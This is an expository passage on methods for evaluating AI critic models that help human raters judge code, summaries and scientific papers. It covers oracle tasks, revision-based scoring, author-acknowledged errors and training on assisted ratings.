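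Tests still have a large advantage over a panel of raters. They exist before the critic says anything, anyone can inspect them, and the critic can't change their results by arguing. Researchers can also remove problems whose instructions don't determine the right answer. They should check every problem for this, since checking only those where the critic and the tests disagree would repeat the mistake of discrepant analysis.

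### An oracle in place of the rater

Some tests of critics need no human judge. Besides the summaries, Saunders and colleagues trained models on four synthetic tasks where a hand-written program, called an *oracle*, could decide whether an answer was correct and whether a critique of it was valid.

| Task | What a valid critique has to identify |
|---|---|
| Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
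| 3-SAT: choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds | A clause that doesn't hold |
| Put a list of words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order |
| Answer several multiple-choice questions about a passage | A wrong answer and the correct one |

For example, if a model gives 1,505,629 as the sum of 505,579 and 900,050, a valid critique is that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4. The researchers chose tasks where judging a critique is easier than judging the answer itself, and they hoped the same would be true of summaries.

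Larger models were generally better at criticising their own wrong answers, although the trend was less clear than for summaries. The researchers also compared two ways to choose between two answers. In one, the model judged whether each answer contained a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each answer, and the oracle judged whether the critique was valid. Critiques worked better for addition and the reading questions, but worse for 3-SAT and for summaries, where people judged the critiques instead of an oracle. In 3-SAT, the model could evidently sometimes tell that an answer was wrong without identifying the clause that failed.

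These tests can show whether a critic finds real flaws and how its ability changes with size or training, but not how people would respond, because an oracle accepts every valid critique and rejects every spurious one. In the formula for the gain from assistance, *bV* + *aI*, *b* is therefore 1 and *a* is 0, so the whole gain consists of valid critiques.

An oracle therefore makes guessing harmless. If a critic offers ten objections and only one is right, the oracle accepts only that one. A rater who accepts 30% of wrong objections would also accept about three of the other nine. The oracle's result is best understood as what the critic could achieve with a rater it can't mislead.

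Of the four tasks, the reading questions are the closest to summarisation, and they are also where the oracle depends most on people. The oracle can calculate a sum, but for a question such as which title best suits a passage, it only looks up the answer that came with the dataset.

### Scoring a critique by the revision it leads to

When no rater's verdict is available, researchers can give the critique to a model, ask for a revised answer and check whether it is better than the original. For code, they can run the tests again on the revised program. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores code critics this way and counts the correct programs that a revision breaks as well as the wrong ones it repairs. If 60 of 100 programs are correct and the revisions repair 10 and break 4, 66 are correct afterwards.

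The gain of six isn't all due to the critic, because a model that rereads its program may find the bug without help. A fair comparison also includes revisions made without a critique. If those bring the total to 65, the critique added only one correct program. The instructions also shouldn't reveal that the program is wrong, since that alone would be a valuable hint. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a study of AI judges of code, avoids giving this hint in a revision prompt by telling the model that nobody knows whether the earlier solution passes all the tests.

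A reviewer can flag more faulty programs without making the revisions clearly better. Dong added one sentence to the reviewer's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests don't cover. The reviewer then flagged 25 of 56 defective programs instead of 10. But the share of programs that passed the hidden tests after one revision rose by only 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 12.1. Some of the new flags may have been invalid, or the model may have failed to fix bugs that the reviewer described correctly.

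For summaries, someone has to judge whether the revised version is better. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used language models as the judges. During training, a critique was rewarded according to how often Qwen-2.5-72B preferred the revised answer to the original. GPT-4 was the judge when the trained critics were tested. On summaries, training raised one small critic's score from 63.4% to 77.4%, just below the 77.6% scored when models revised their own summaries without a separate critic. The other four critics scored between 83.7% and 89.6% after training.

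This method replaces the raters' preferences with GPT-4's, and GPT-4 may favor revised summaries just for the way they read. Yu and colleagues also checked revised answers against answer keys and tests, but only for mathematics and code, where they report that their trained critics beat the untrained ones on every benchmark.

If the original raters also judge the revisions, the check can't reveal their mistakes about what counts as a flaw. Suppose raters wrongly believe that every summary should give the narrator's age. A critic that has learned from them complains that the age is missing, a model adds it, and the raters prefer the new version. The revision would count as an improvement, although the original had no flaw. Saunders and colleagues also had raters compare revised summaries with the originals, so their results share this weakness. Even by the raters' judgment, critiques helped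 more than direct revision only when the model first selected the best of several critiques. Writing several direct revisions and keeping the best did at least as well.

Revisions are more informative when the critique proposes a specific correction. A reviewer can recalculate a corrected formula or look up a corrected date in the passage, but has much less to check when the critique is "The summary should say more about the king." Bianchi and colleagues report that their checker for published papers suggested a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified.

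### Errors that authors concede

An author's admission of a mistake is more credible than most reviewers' criticism. Authors usually know their own work well and have a reason to defend it, especially after publication, when a serious error can lead to a retraction.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of scientific manuscripts with errors that their authors acknowledged or a retraction notice described. The critics under test had no part in these acknowledgments or notices, so they can't have persuaded the authors that an error exists. But the benchmark includes only errors that somebody has already found, and the manuscripts may have others. A critic can also identify the right theorem as flawed but give an irrelevant reason, and a careless grader might count that as a success.

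Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs. A single call to the model found 55.2% of them. The Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model but divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. An AI grader decided whether each report contained the known error, and one of the researchers checked every grade. This is more evidence that extra computation improves recall, but the test didn't count false claims.

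Any study that tests critics on retracted papers should also run them on comparable papers without known errors to check for false claims, because some models report errors almost everywhere. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three language models reported "clear errors" in most of the articles they read from eight journals, and one reported them in nearly all. A manual check of 30 articles found that some claims were wrong and others were correct but trivial. In two cases, the problem seemed plausible but was too complex to confirm.

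Jayaram and colleagues also gave their tool to authors who were about to submit papers to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 authors) | ICML (733 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| It found a significant theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Its feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |

Spending more than an hour on a repair is stronger evidence that an author accepts a flaw than clicking a button. One author reported a simple bug that had gone unnoticed for months and took seven or eight new pages to fix. But the tool reviewed over 4,700 submissions and only 857 people answered the survey, so people with good experiences to report may be overrepresented. These authors had also read the tool's argument before they accepted that anything was wrong. They were better equipped than most raters to reject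 a false claim, but the tool did sometimes call correct proofs wrong, and we can't tell from the survey how many false claims they accepted.

The absence of objections is much weaker evidence than a concession. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a mathematical proof that passed twelve rounds of AI checks before another AI checker, OSVerify, found an error. OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematics papers released by OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the papers' main conclusions still held. An expert can check whether a disputed step in a proof fails, so there is less room for persuasion than in a dispute about emphasis.

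To check a summary, researchers could ask the person who wrote the original text. A journalist can say with authority that a summary misstates what their article claimed. But writers may think everything they wrote is important, which would make them poor judges of what a summary should leave out.

### Training models on assisted ratings

Developers ultimately want critics to improve the models they train. They could test this directly by training two copies of a model, one on ratings from assisted raters and one on ratings from unaided raters, and comparing the results. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal evaluation but found it too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

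They also give a reason the assumption might fail. A critic can remove some of the raters' biases and add new ones, and training responds strongly to consistent bias. If unaided raters make scattered mistakes, many will cancel out over thousands of ratings. But if a critic persuades every rater that a harmless coding habit is a bug, the model will learn to avoid that habit, even if the assisted ratings are more accurate on average.

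For code, hidden tests could show which of the two trained models is better. Both groups of raters should have the same number of paid hours, because a developer who didn't pay for assistance could spend that money on more ratings. The result would apply to the critic, raters and training as a whole, and wouldn't show which critiques were valid.

For summaries, the result of the comparison again depends on who judges. Assisted raters would probably prefer the model trained on assisted ratings, because it has learned to avoid whatever the critic flags. Unaided raters might prefer the model trained on unaided ratings for a similar reason. The comparison needs a standard that neither model was trained on, such as the expert panels or adjudicated gold labels described in earlier sections.

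### From checkable tasks to open-ended text

A critic that helps people judge programs may not help them judge summaries. Its ability to read closely and notice contradictions probably carries over to some extent. The raters' ability to reject false critiques is less likely to, because a programmer can trace a disputed line of code with a test input, while a complaint about a neglected theme may have no equivalent check. The definition of a flaw doesn't carry over at all, because a program is wrong if it fails its tests, and no such test can determine how much of a summary a subplot deserves.

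Results vary even among checkable tasks. In Dong's study, eight readings by the same reviewer flagged 30.0% of faulty programs and 16.0% of correct ones on general code. On scientific code, they flagged 72.8% and 36.0%. Those figures rose to 87.7% and 68.7% when the instructions described the whole problem instead of one step. Among the synthetic tasks, critiques beat a simple yes-or-no judgement on two but lost to it on 3-SAT. The differences between the two kinds of code are a reason not to assume that performance on code carries over to stories.

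There is little direct evidence of transfer. CriticGPT, which was trained only on code, identified problems in other kinds of answers, but contractors who had read its critiques decided whether those problems were real. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that critics could help with research proposals or writing by breaking a vague judgement into smaller claims that are easier to check, but their experiments don't test this.

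Researchers could test whether results on checkable tasks predict how well critics help with summaries by scoring a few dozen critics on both checkable tasks and summaries with carefully adjudicated flaws. If the critics that most improve verdicts on code also most improve verdicts on summaries, the checkable tasks would be a useful guide. The critics should have similar general ability, because a large modern model will beat a small old one at nearly everything, which would create a correlation without showing that skill at criticism transfers.

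Researchers could also measure the conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified. They could record whether raters reread the relevant part of the passage before accepting a critique, and use sham critiques to find out how often raters accept false ones. If raters check as often and reject shams as reliably as they do with code, one important reason to doubt the transfer would be gone.

Researchers could also check part of a summary's quality against an outcome. One group of people could read only the summary and answer questions about the passage, with an answer key based on the passage. If a summary leads its readers to say that the narrator is nineteen when she is nine, it has failed regardless of anyone's opinion of it. Researchers could then test whether assisted raters are better than unaided ones at predicting which summaries will mislead readers.

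The choice of questions still reflects someone's view of what the summary should cover. But question writers can work before seeing any summary or critique, and researchers can repeat the test with questions from different people. If the critic still helped, that would be good evidence for its claims about errors and important omissions. Readers would still have to judge style and emphasis.
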